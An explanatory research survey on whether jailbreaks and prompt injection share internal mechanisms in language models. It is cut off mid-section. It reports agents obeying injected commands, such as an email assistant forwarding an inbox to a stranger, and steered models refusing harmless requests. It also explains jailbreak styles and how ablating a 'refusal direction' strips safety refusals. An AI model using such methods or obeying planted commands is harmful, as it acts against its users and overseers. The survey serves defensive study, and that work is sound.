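# Do content-safety failures and security failures in language models share mechanisms?

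## What are the two kinds of failure, and what would count as a shared mechanism?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can fail under attack in two ways. In a content-safety failure, a model produces content that its developer trained it to withhold, usually because the user asked for it. In a security failure, a model acts for someone who has no authority over it, against the interests of the person it serves. Companies tend to assign the two problems to different teams. Whether that division makes sense depends partly on whether both failures come from the same fault in the model.

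Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make an incendiary weapon, and the chatbot refuses. The user asks again as part of a role-play, and the chatbot gives the recipe. The second prompt is a jailbreak, a prompt with which a user gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates the other failure with an email assistant. The user asks the assistant to read out the latest message, which is a friendly note about a meeting except for one line containing a command to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The assistant forwards it. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows a command placed in material it reads. The injection is indirect when a third party planted the command, as here. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can call tools, for example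 to send mail, run code or browse. Real products have had the same weakness. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of injection techniques, lists EchoLeak, a working exploit that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the victim.

### One stream of text

The email assistant receives orders through the same channel as everything else it reads. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe a model's whole input as one continuous stream of tokens (words and fragments of words), which includes the developer's set-up text, the user's questions, retrieved web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Role tags divide the stream by marking whether text comes from the system, the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Each tag is supposed to determine how the model treats the text. The model should respond to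 user text. It should use tool text as outside material but never obey it. It may trust its own reasoning and act on it.

The provider controls the tags, but they are more input to the same network and enforce nothing by themselves. The model has to learn from training to follow instructions that come after some tags and not others.

Developers train for this in several ways. Instruction training shows the model many requests paired with good responses, so that it learns to follow the instructions in a text instead of just continuing the text. Refusal training adds exceptions by teaching the model to decline requests its developer considers harmful. The instruction hierarchy puts system instructions first, then developer instructions, user instructions, and finally tool output.

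Wallace and colleagues compared the models of 2024 to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. They trained a model to follow lower-ranking instructions only when these fit the higher-ranking ones. For example, if a developer sets up a car-sales bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should comply, because the request fits the developer's purpose. To teach this, they split a compound request into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. They also trained it to answer as if it had never seen any instruction that clashed with a higher-ranking one. For web browsing, they assumed that every instruction on a page clashed.

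Ordinary training data pushes in the same direction. *When Context Gets Root*, a 2026 study of the software that surrounds agents, points out that much of this data now consists of conversations already divided into roles, in which models mostly follow system text. The study concludes that such data and deliberate training in the hierarchy together lead models to trust system and user text more and tool output less.

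Refusals can go into the same ranking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rulebook for its models, assigns every policy and instruction a level of authority, and neither users nor developers can override the hard safety rules. Under the October 2025 version of the rulebook (OpenAI, 2025), the model must obey users and developers except in categories that require a refusal or a safe partial answer. Damianakis and Psounis, summarising several vendors' documents, put the trainer's safety rules in the top tier. They describe jailbreaks as attacks on that tier and injections as violations of the order among the tiers below.

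This makes the two failures look like one, since in both a lower authority overrides a higher one. But a rulebook describes how a company wants its model to behave, and the model can learn two of its rules in different ways. Wallace and colleagues go further and argue that the absence of instruction privileges is the mechanism underlying both jailbreaks and injections. Yet they grant that jailbreaks often do not conflict with any earlier instruction, which fits poorly with that claim. When a user talks a model that has no system prompt into something harmful, the user overcomes a trained habit of refusing, not a written instruction. It is an open question whether that habit works inside the model anything like a ranking of instructions.

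### Willison's distinction and Schulhoff's change of mind

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as part of a database command. In a March 2024 entry in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts on his weblog, Willison (2025) distinguished it from jailbreaking. Jailbreaking, he wrote, attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application built on top of a model. Prompt injection works because the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somewhere else, and an attack that doesn't rely on this is not prompt injection.

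Willison thought the distinction mattered in practice because a filter trained on examples of jailbreaks may catch a request for a weapon recipe but miss a polite line asking an assistant to forward the latest sales figures, since nothing in that line looks forbidden. He also thought injection was more serious. As he saw it in 2024, the usual result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, whereas the harm from an injection depends on what the application can do.

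Sander Schulhoff came to this view a month before that post. He had run HackAPrompt, a large public competition in attacking language models, and had written the academic paper on it. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) admits that he had read hundreds of papers and posts without finding a clear definition, so he made one up. He defined prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking as the special case in which the bad thing broke a company's terms of service. Then, in an argument on X over whether a new attack using invisible text was really prompt injection, a comment by Willison persuaded him that the terms refer to distinct problems.

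In Schulhoff's example, prompt injection and jailbreaking produce the same bad output. A website uses a language model to recommend books based on visitors' descriptions of their personality. One visitor instead types an order to write a threat against a politician, and the model writes it. This is prompt injection, because the visitor has overridden the site's instructions. It would be a jailbreak if the same person coaxed the same threat out of a chatbot that had no such instructions.

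He also wrote that injection is an architectural problem, because models cannot tell the developer's instructions from the user's, while jailbreaking may come from the architecture or from training. A later version, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), keeps this explanation and adds that both attacks can lead to the same harms. The explanation is a reasonable theory about mechanisms, but neither version supports it with measurements.

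Later writers agree that jailbreaks and injections differ but disagree about how. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes them by what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works, so one attack can be both. Standards bodies divide the field in still other ways. Willison himself saw a lot of overlap. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the set-up text, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can break defences against injection.

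### Three differences at once

The chatbot and email assistant cases differ in three ways. The request comes from the user in the chatbot case and from a third party in the email case. A weapon recipe is harmful whoever wants it, whereas forwarding email is harmless in itself and is wrong here only because a stranger ordered it. The chatbot produces words, while the email assistant takes an action. Many cases mix these features.

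| Case | Who asks | What makes the request wrong | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives forbidden advice | User | Harmful content | Words |
| An email assistant forwards the inbox because a message told it to | Third party | Missing authority | Action |
| An agent harasses someone at its own user's request | User | Harmful content | Action |
| A customer gets a support bot to reveal the developer's confidential instructions | User | Missing authority | Words |
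| An employee gets an agent to open salary records that the employee may not see | User | Missing authority | Action |
| Hidden text on a web page makes a summary recommend a product | Third party | Missing authority | Words |
| Hidden text on a web page makes a summary include forbidden advice | Third party | Both | Words |

The last two rows are reasonable, since *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark for injection, counts wrong answers and harmful content as violations, along with leaks of private information and unauthorised actions.

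A fair comparison changes one column and keeps the others fixed. Comparing the chatbot with the agent that harasses someone shows whether moving from words to actions matters. The salary records case and the forwarded inbox case differ mainly in who asks. Comparing a chatbot's score on a jailbreak test with an agent's score on an injection test changes all three columns, so it can't show which one caused a difference in the scores. The columns are not fully independent, because a third party lacks authority unless the user has granted some.

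Telling when an instruction lacks authority is harder than the table suggests. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) defines the two failures as formal conditions. Let O be the set of objectives a model may pursue, and o₀ the objective in the user's prompt. A jailbreak occurs when the user is a legitimate source but o₀ ∉ O. Let S be the set of authenticated sources, and let H equal 1 if an action serves the user's objective and 0 if it does not. An indirect injection occurs when the agent follows an instruction from a source outside S and H = 0. The condition on H is needed because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions from outside S. A recipe website is outside S, for example, but if a user asks an agent to follow the recipe, obeying the line about oven temperature serves the user's objective, so H = 1.

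Their definition does not fit all of their own examples. In one, a recipe page names the payment card that the agent should use to buy the ingredients. Paying serves the shopping task, so H = 1, and their general formula counts the action as secure. Yet they reasonably class it as a violation, because only the user should choose the card. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) proposes checking what authority a source has over the particular decision, which looks like the right fix. The recipe page has authority over how to use the oven, but not over which card to use. By the same principle, a buyer's false claim of damage is not an injection if the task was only to report the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund.

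People also disagree about what counts as harm. In June 2026, a US government directive over a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to disable its model Claude Fable 5 for all customers (Willison, 2026). Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen the government's report, said that the model had refused to review flawed code for security problems and then complied with a request to fix the code. The government considered this a jailbreak, but Moussouris called it "the model working as intended", since defenders need such a model to repair code.

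Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an agent might ignore an injected command, such as one to send a file of passwords to a stranger. It may ignore the command because it came from a web page, which has no authority to give commands. Or it may recognise the request as a familiar attack and refuse it, as it would if a user had asked. Only the first is a defence based on source. An injection test full of obviously harmful commands will therefore partly measure how well a model detects harm, and will make content-safety and security failures look more alike than they are. Tests can avoid this problem by using injected commands that would be acceptable if they came from the user.

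### Three meanings of "shared mechanism"

The claim that the two failures share a mechanism may mean that both have the same cause in training, that both depend on the same internal signal, or that the same remedy works for both. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The obvious candidate for a common cause is instruction training. A model that has learned to follow instructions in text may follow them whether they come from a manipulative user or from a line planted in an email. To test this, researchers would start from one base model, vary the amount or kind of instruction training, and measure both failures in each version. Failure rates that rise and fall together would support a common cause, while a change in only one would count against it. Evidence that each failure has its own gap in the training data would also count against it, for example if content-safety failures came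 from too few refusals and security failures from too few conflicts between sources. Comparisons between finished models from different companies are weak evidence, because a company that spends heavily on safety may do well on both tests for unrelated reasons.

A common internal signal would be some quantity inside the model whose wrong value lets both attacks through. Evidence for it would be that changing this quantity changes both behaviours in cases matched as above. The clearest evidence against it would be two changes, one that switches jailbreaks on and off without affecting injections and another that does the reverse. The mechanism could also be partly shared. A model might compute harmfulness in one place and the source of an instruction in another, then pass both results to a single late stage that determines whether it complies. Researchers would then report one shared mechanism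 if they examined only the late stage, and two mechanisms if they examined only the earlier ones.

For a company deciding how to organise its teams, the most important claim is that the two failures have a common remedy, so that a defence built against one will also reduce the other. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues reported that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the instruction hierarchy raised its robustness to jailbreaks by more than 30%, even though they had left all jailbreaks out of the training data. But the model also ignored or refused some harmless requests. A model that refuses more requests of every kind will resist both attacks, so a test of a common remedy has to count over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless or authorised requests. It should also use adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, because a defence may only have learned to recognise older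 attacks.

None of these claims establishes the others. Removing an assistant's ability to send email prevents it from sending abusive messages for its user and from leaking the inbox to a stranger, but this is not evidence about what happens inside the model. One kind of training could also produce two separate internal faults.

### Reading a signal and changing it

Claims about a model's internal signals are based on its activations. As the model processes text, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Activations encode whatever the model has computed so far, but nobody can read them directly.

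Researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. To learn whether a model registers who is speaking, they collect activations from text with known roles and train the probe to name the role. Ye and colleagues explain that ordinary conversations are poor training data for this because text under the user tag also sounds like a user, full of questions and requests, so the probe may learn the style instead of the tag. They took passages of web text that belonged to no conversation and wrapped each passage in five different role tags in turn. Because the words were identical under every tag, the probe could learn only the tag's effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) builds its role probes on the same principle, with 630 documents for fitting and 70 for checking.

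Even a well-built probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. The model may not use it, or the signal may only correlate with whatever causes the behavior. For example, if a probe finds that an agent represents a planted command as user text shortly before obeying it, the misreading may have caused the obedience, or some feature of the wording may have caused both.

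Changing the input is one way to test for cause. Ye and colleagues took attacks that imitated the style of a model's own reasoning and used another model to reword them, keeping the argument but removing the style. The average attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, fell from 61% to 10%. Style therefore strongly affects whether these attacks work. The rewording alone does not show that style works by changing how the model represents who is speaking, because new wording also changes many other things in the activations.

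Testing that step requires an intervention, which means changing the model's activations as it runs while keeping the text the same. Researchers can add a vector to the activations at some layer, remove the part along a chosen direction, or copy in activations from a run on a different text. The best-known target is the refusal direction. Moving the activations along it makes a model more or less likely to refuse. If pushing the activations towards "tool output" stops an agent from obeying a command it would otherwise obey, the source signal affects whether the agent obeys. If the same push also makes a chatbot resist a jailbreak, that is evidence that the two kinds of failure share a signal.

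Interventions can also mislead. A large enough intervention in almost any direction will disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may stop obeying attackers because it has stopped doing anything useful. Careful experiments compare the chosen direction with interventions of the same size in random directions, and check that the model still handles ordinary requests. Interventions also require access to the model's internals, which outside researchers have for open-weight models but generally lack for the strongest commercial ones.

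## What happens inside a model when it refuses, and when a jailbreak succeeds?

When a chat model refuses to explain how to build a weapon, its activations differ from those when it answers a question about baking. Much of what researchers know about jailbreaks builds on this difference. They have measured it mostly in open-weight models of modest size that produce text and have no tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents and the largest commercial systems.

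### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded activations at the tokens just after the instruction, where role tags close the user's turn and the model is about to answer. At a given layer and position, let μ be the average activation for the harmful instructions and ν the average for the harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between them:

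r = μ − ν

Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate for r. The researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions while changing the model's other behaviour least.

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1. The projection of an activation x is the dot product x · r̂, which measures how far x lies along the refusal direction.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose μ = (4, 5) and ν = (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request has a projection of 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4. Suppose also that this toy model refuses whenever the projection is above 3.9, halfway between the projections of μ and ν.

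| Request | Activation | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmless request | (1, 1) | 1.4 | Answers |
| Average harmful request | (4, 5) | 6.4 | Refuses |
| Weapon recipe, asked plainly | (4, 6) | 7.2 | Refuses |
| Weapon recipe, inside a role-play | (4, 1) | 3.2 | Answers |
| Weapon recipe, in innocent-sounding words | (0, 4) | 3.2 | Answers |

Both disguises lower the projection from 7.2 to 3.2, the role-play entirely through the second coordinate and the rewording mostly through the first. The projection alone is not enough to distinguish them, which matters in real models.

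To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Arditi and colleagues changed activations while the models ran. Without any change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Removing the component along r̂ made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding r to the activations for 100 harmless requests made the models refuse more often. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

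Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their experiments show that it has a causal effect in every model they tried. The experiments don't show that the direction represents harmfulness, because the two sets of instructions differed both in how harmful they were and in whether the model refused them. They also don't show that no other direction would work, or that ordinary jailbreaks succeed by lowering the projection onto this direction. The researchers offer preliminary evidence on the last point for one class of attack, finding that apparently meaningless text appended to a request suppressed the refusal signal.

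One of their results suggests that something in Llama-2 7B's system prompt can make it refuse even after it loses the direction behind its trained refusals. With the direction removed, the model complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in a second benchmark when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% when it had its default one, which contains explicit safety guidelines. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal. Arditi and colleagues caution that the wording of the prompts does not seem to explain the whole difference between the two models.

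### Refusing from training and refusing on instruction

Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested this difference directly in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026). They asked how many directions a researcher needs to switch refusal on and off reliably. They compared safety refusals, which a model has learned to give to harmful requests, with refusals of harmless questions by a model told to refuse everything.

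One direction was enough to control safety refusals in both models tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and adding more directions helped little. This supports Arditi and colleagues, with the qualification that more than one direction can work. Three statistical methods produced three different directions for the Qwen model, and each controlled refusal about equally well.

Removing even five directions together did not restore normal answers when the models had been instructed to refuse. The Llama model kept refusing, and the Qwen model gave damaged answers. Wang and colleagues had derived these directions from finished replies and the safety directions from requests, so some of the contrast between instructed and safety refusals may come from the method. In another test, which avoids that problem, they removed the safety directions from a model that was refusing on instruction, and it mostly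 kept refusing.

This result bears on the argument by Wallace and colleagues that jailbreaks and injections both stem from missing instruction privileges. If a trained refusal worked inside the model as obedience to a high-ranking instruction, the same intervention should disable both trained and instructed refusals, but it did not in these two small models. However, an order to refuse everything is an extreme case, and a model may handle more ordinary instructions differently.

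### Recognising harm without refusing

In the toy example, the first coordinate could stand for whether the model represents a request as harmful, and the second for whether it is about to refuse. The role-play would then leave the harm signal at 4 and cut the refusal signal to 1. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that real models also represent the two separately.

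"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" examines activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing role tags. Models refuse far less often when those tags are missing, which suggests that refusal forms there. The paper also examines the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. Activations for the accepted harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but close to those for other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. The activations therefore tracked whether a request was harmful at the earlier position and whether the model would refuse it at the later one.

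Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from the earlier position in the same way as the refusal direction, by subtracting averages. Pushing activations along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions differ. The researchers therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

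The harmfulness half of this test is convincing because the push produced an affirmative word, whereas a general tendency to refuse would have produced a negative one. The refusal half is weaker. A reader of the LessWrong post by Zhao and colleagues pointed out that answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may act shallowly, by making words associated with refusal more likely. If so, the push could have favoured "No" regardless of what the model represented about harm.

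The separation helps explain some jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector. For Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of prompts that try to persuade the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

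Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most responsible for refusal and ran each model with these heads on and off. What they call the recognition axis is the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests with the heads off. The execution axis is the change in activations from switching the heads on for harmful requests, minus the corresponding change for harmless requests. The subtraction removes the heads' effects that are unrelated to refusal.

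Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposites. Between the axes, it was about −0.9 in early layers and approached the value for random pairs of vectors in deep layers, where a model can carry one signal without the other.

Wu and colleagues also claim a double dissociation, in which changing one axis does not affect the other's function. Removing the execution axis did disable refusal. The other half of the claim, that a model can be made to recognize harm without refusing, holds for only one of their three models. They pushed 100 ambiguous prompts along the recognition axis and counted how often each model treated them as harmful. In those cases, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 9.5% of the time and otherwise gave harmful content with a warning, while Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B refused more than 93% of the time.

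### What different jailbreaks suppress

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plotted three types of successful jailbreak with harmfulness on one axis and refusal on the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, plain harmful requests scored high on both axes, and harmless requests scored low on both. Jailbreaks that give the model a persona suppressed refusal but kept the harmfulness signal. Those that reword the request until it sounds acceptable suppressed the harmfulness signal but kept refusal active. Requests hidden in computer code suppressed both and landed near the harmless requests. Qwen2.5-7B showed similar patterns.

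So the model can fail to detect the harm in a request, or detect it and answer anyway. Reworded requests succeeded even though the refusal direction was active, which is unexpected if that direction controls refusal. Perhaps the signal was too weak, or something later in the network overrode it. Either way, a high refusal score before the answer begins does not guarantee a refusal.

Chua and colleagues then looked at both signals in the first 32 tokens of each answer. Once the model was writing harmful text, the signals returned strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the code attack. A model that had not detected the harm in the request therefore often detected it in its own reply, but only after it had started answering.

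If this gap between recognition and refusal lets jailbreaks through, closing it should make them less successful. Chua and colleagues trained models so that the two signals would rise together on harmful material, both before and during the answer. Average attack success rates fell by a factor of more than four, and over-refusal did not increase. The result fits the explanation, but the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for some of the improvement.

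### What can override a refusal signal

Several studies from 2026 examined what happens between the refusal signal and the reply. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found two groups of attention heads with opposing effects. Safety heads supported refusal, while continuation heads supported the tendency, learned in pretraining, to continue the preceding text. On one set of jailbreak prompts, amplifying three safety heads in Llama-2 7B lowered the attack success rate from 16% to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The safety heads behaved differently in different models, but the competition between refusal and continuation may still be general.

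A model's persona also affects whether it refuses. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) derived a direction for a compliant persona from prompts that told a model to behave compliantly or not. Adding this direction to Llama-3.1-8B cut its refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. The persona direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction (cosine similarity −0.18), so it was not just the refusal direction reversed. Adding the refusal direction back restored some refusals at late layers but did not help at an early layer, which suggests that the persona blocks the refusal signal after the model has computed it.

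Zhong and Li added the persona component at layer 20. Removing it at the same layer brought refusals back to 96.8%, their most striking result, but that removal mostly undid the addition. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, and this restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction at that layer left them at 1.6%.

The fall in refusals also overstates how much harmful help the altered model gave. It complied with 42.2% of the requests, and 56.2% of its replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate. The experiment shows that a persona signal can block refusal, but the researchers created the persona by changing activations, so it doesn't show that ordinary role-play prompts succeed this way.

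Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested a small DeepSeek model that reasons in writing before it answers. They gave it 100 harmful requests that it normally refused, and varied the push away from refusal and the written reasoning separately.

| Push away from refusal | Written reasoning | Requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
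| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten during the push | 94% |
| No | Taken from the run with the push | 48% |

The same push worked better without the original reasoning (second and third rows), so that reasoning helped to sustain refusal. Reasoning written during the push was enough by itself to produce compliance in nearly half of cases (last row). Whether the model refuses therefore depends partly on reasoning that it writes and then takes as input. Yang and colleagues studied only one model and did not test which steps in the reasoning matter. But in such a model, measuring the refusal direction at the end of the prompt misses the effect of the reasoning that follows.

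### Producing the harmful answer

After a jailbreak gets past refusal, the model still has to write the harmful text. Orgad, Wei and colleagues studied this step in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) by examining the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, instead of its activations. They scored every weight by how much it contributed to harmful answers from jailbroken models, then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

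The weights involved made up only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Without them, models gave much less harmful help under several kinds of jailbreak and did nearly as well as before on most tests of general ability. The largest loss was in following instructions, and the models also refused more harmless requests. Extra refusals do not fully explain the drop in harmful help, because when the researchers disabled refusal as well, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer.

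The weights that Orgad and colleagues found using malware requests also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different types of harm overlapped considerably, but they had almost no overlap with the set for trivia questions. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Recognition seems less uniform, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary by risk category.

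Training appears to create much of this separation. In OLMo-3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from successive stages of training, the separation grew as alignment training went on. Orgad and colleagues note that these weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model with only these weights cannot function.

A content-safety failure therefore involves at least three separable processes: detecting harm, refusing, and producing the harmful content. An agent that forwards an inbox on a stranger's orders may not need any of the weights used to produce harmful content, because forwarding mail is an ordinary task. Orgad and colleagues tested only harmful content, so the claim about agents is still a guess.

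### Do jailbreaks even share a mechanism with each other?

It makes little sense to ask whether jailbreaks and prompt injection share a mechanism unless jailbreaks themselves have a common one. The main evidence that they do comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They used 25 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and four chat models of that period. For each effective type, they subtracted the average activation for the plain requests from the average for the same requests with the jailbreak applied. Most of the resulting jailbreak vectors had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6 with one another.

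They then took attacks that had succeeded and subtracted a jailbreak vector while the model processed them. A vector from one type of jailbreak also stopped other types. On average, at most 14% of the attacks still worked, whichever vector they used. With a random vector of the same size, between 57% and 71% still worked, and some of the rest failed only because the model produced broken output.

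Some of this similarity may come from the way Ball and colleagues built the vectors, so it may be weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks. Let p be the average activation for the plain requests, and a and b the averages for two types of jailbreak. The jailbreak vectors are a − p and b − p. Suppose that a, b and p all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, so that the two jailbreaks have nothing in common. Then (a − p) · (b − p) = p · p, each difference is √2 times as long as p, and the cosine similarity is exactly 0.5. Real activations don't fit these assumptions exactly, but subtracting the same baseline from both averages could by itself produce a similarity of around 0.5.

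The same problem affects the test in which vectors from one type of jailbreak stopped jailbreaks of another type. Subtracting a − p moves the activations towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses, so it might stop many jailbreaks whether or not they share a mechanism.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request seem harmless to the model. Most of the successful ones lowered the model's harmfulness signal, but those that lowered it most were not the most successful. One persona jailbreak worked on 97% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B while lowering the signal relatively little. They mainly measured the signal at the end-of-instruction tag, where later work found a refusal signal as well as a harmfulness signal, so their measurement may have mixed the two. Averaging over the whole prompt gave similar but mostly weaker results.

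*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) found much more variety. The researchers assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes on five models to predict from a prompt's activations whether the attack would succeed. When the training data included every method, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% in three of the models. The researchers then left one method at a time out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing, though those for the Mistral model transferred better.

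Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. Their probes may also have learned to identify the jailbreak method and how often it usually worked, which would not help with a new method. But when the researchers used the probes to guide changes to activations, the models' compliance rates changed, so the probes had captured something that affects compliance.

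The two studies are compatible if jailbreaks start in different ways but all lead the model to begin complying. For example, one attack may hide the harm, while another may suppress refusal directly. Kirch and colleagues looked for features that predict success from the prompt, and Ball and colleagues tested a correction that moves the model back towards refusing. Chua and colleagues found different positions for persona, rewording and code attacks, which also suggests that these attacks work in different ways.

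*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) gives clearer evidence of how far the route depends on the particular model. The researchers used models with 1 billion parameters from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They put each run through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and correlated the rates at which pairs of models failed to refuse.

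Which prompts worked correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data. Changing the run therefore affected which prompts worked far more than changing the data did, although the data had a large effect on how often a model failed overall. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

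At a correlation of 0.811, models from different runs still share many weaknesses, and larger models may vary less. But most of the measurements of refusal and harmfulness come from one released version of each model. A detail found in a single version, such as the layer at which a persona blocks refusal, may be an accident of its pretraining run. Comparing jailbreaks on one model with injections on another would also mix differences between the attacks with differences between the training runs.

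## What happens inside an agent when it obeys an injected command?

"Forward this to Anna" is an instruction when the user types it, but data when it appears in an email the user wants summarised. An agent therefore can't decide from the wording alone whether to obey. It has to work out the command's source role, meaning whether the text counts as an instruction from someone entitled to give it or as data to process.

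An agent that obeys an injected command may have failed to identify which role the command came from, or its activations may have reflected the problem without affecting its behavior. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the second failure is common, though some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

### Reading the source role

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations distinguish orders from data when surface cues don't. They built prompts around 60 short commands, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76." In one version of each prompt, the user asks the model to execute the command, and in the other, to summarise a note containing it. Quoted text is often data, so a probe might just learn to detect quotation marks. To prevent this, the researchers wrote each version with and without them. Six sets of paraphrases brought the total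 to 60 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 1,440 prompts for each model.

Researchers trained probes on activations at the last token before the model acts. In the strictest test, the test data reversed the relationship between role and quotation marks found in the training data, so a probe that relied on the marks would fail.

They report results as AUROC, a standard measure for classifiers. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen order higher than a randomly chosen piece of data. If a probe scores three orders at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two pieces of data at 0.5 and 0.2, the order has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms once someone sets a threshold for acting on its scores.

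In the strictest test, the probes scored 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only seven surface features, including length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508, so quotation marks and length do not explain the result.

However, the seven features leave out the words around the command, which determine whether the model is about to calculate a sum or summarise a note. The probe may therefore be partly detecting the upcoming task instead of the command's authority. Both versions also come from the user, so this test doesn't cover commands from a third party.

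### Changing the signal

To find out whether the signal affects behaviour, Yu and colleagues computed a role direction in the same way as the refusal direction. They subtracted the average activation for data (ν) from the average for orders (μ), at the same layer and token, and scaled the result to length 1:

d = (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖

They then took 100 pairs of user requests, one calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. While the model processed one request (the recipient), they copied in part of its activation from the other (the donor). If h is the recipient's activation and h′ the donor's, the altered activation is

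h + [(h′ − h) · d] d

This gives the recipient the donor's position along the role direction and leaves the rest of its activation unchanged.

Swapping the role component at layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B's 28 layers changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of pairs. Swapping everything else at those layers changed it in only 4% to 7%. At layers 8, 12 and 16, swapping the role component never changed the choice. The researchers conclude that a probe can detect source role at earlier layers than those where a change along the role direction affects the action.

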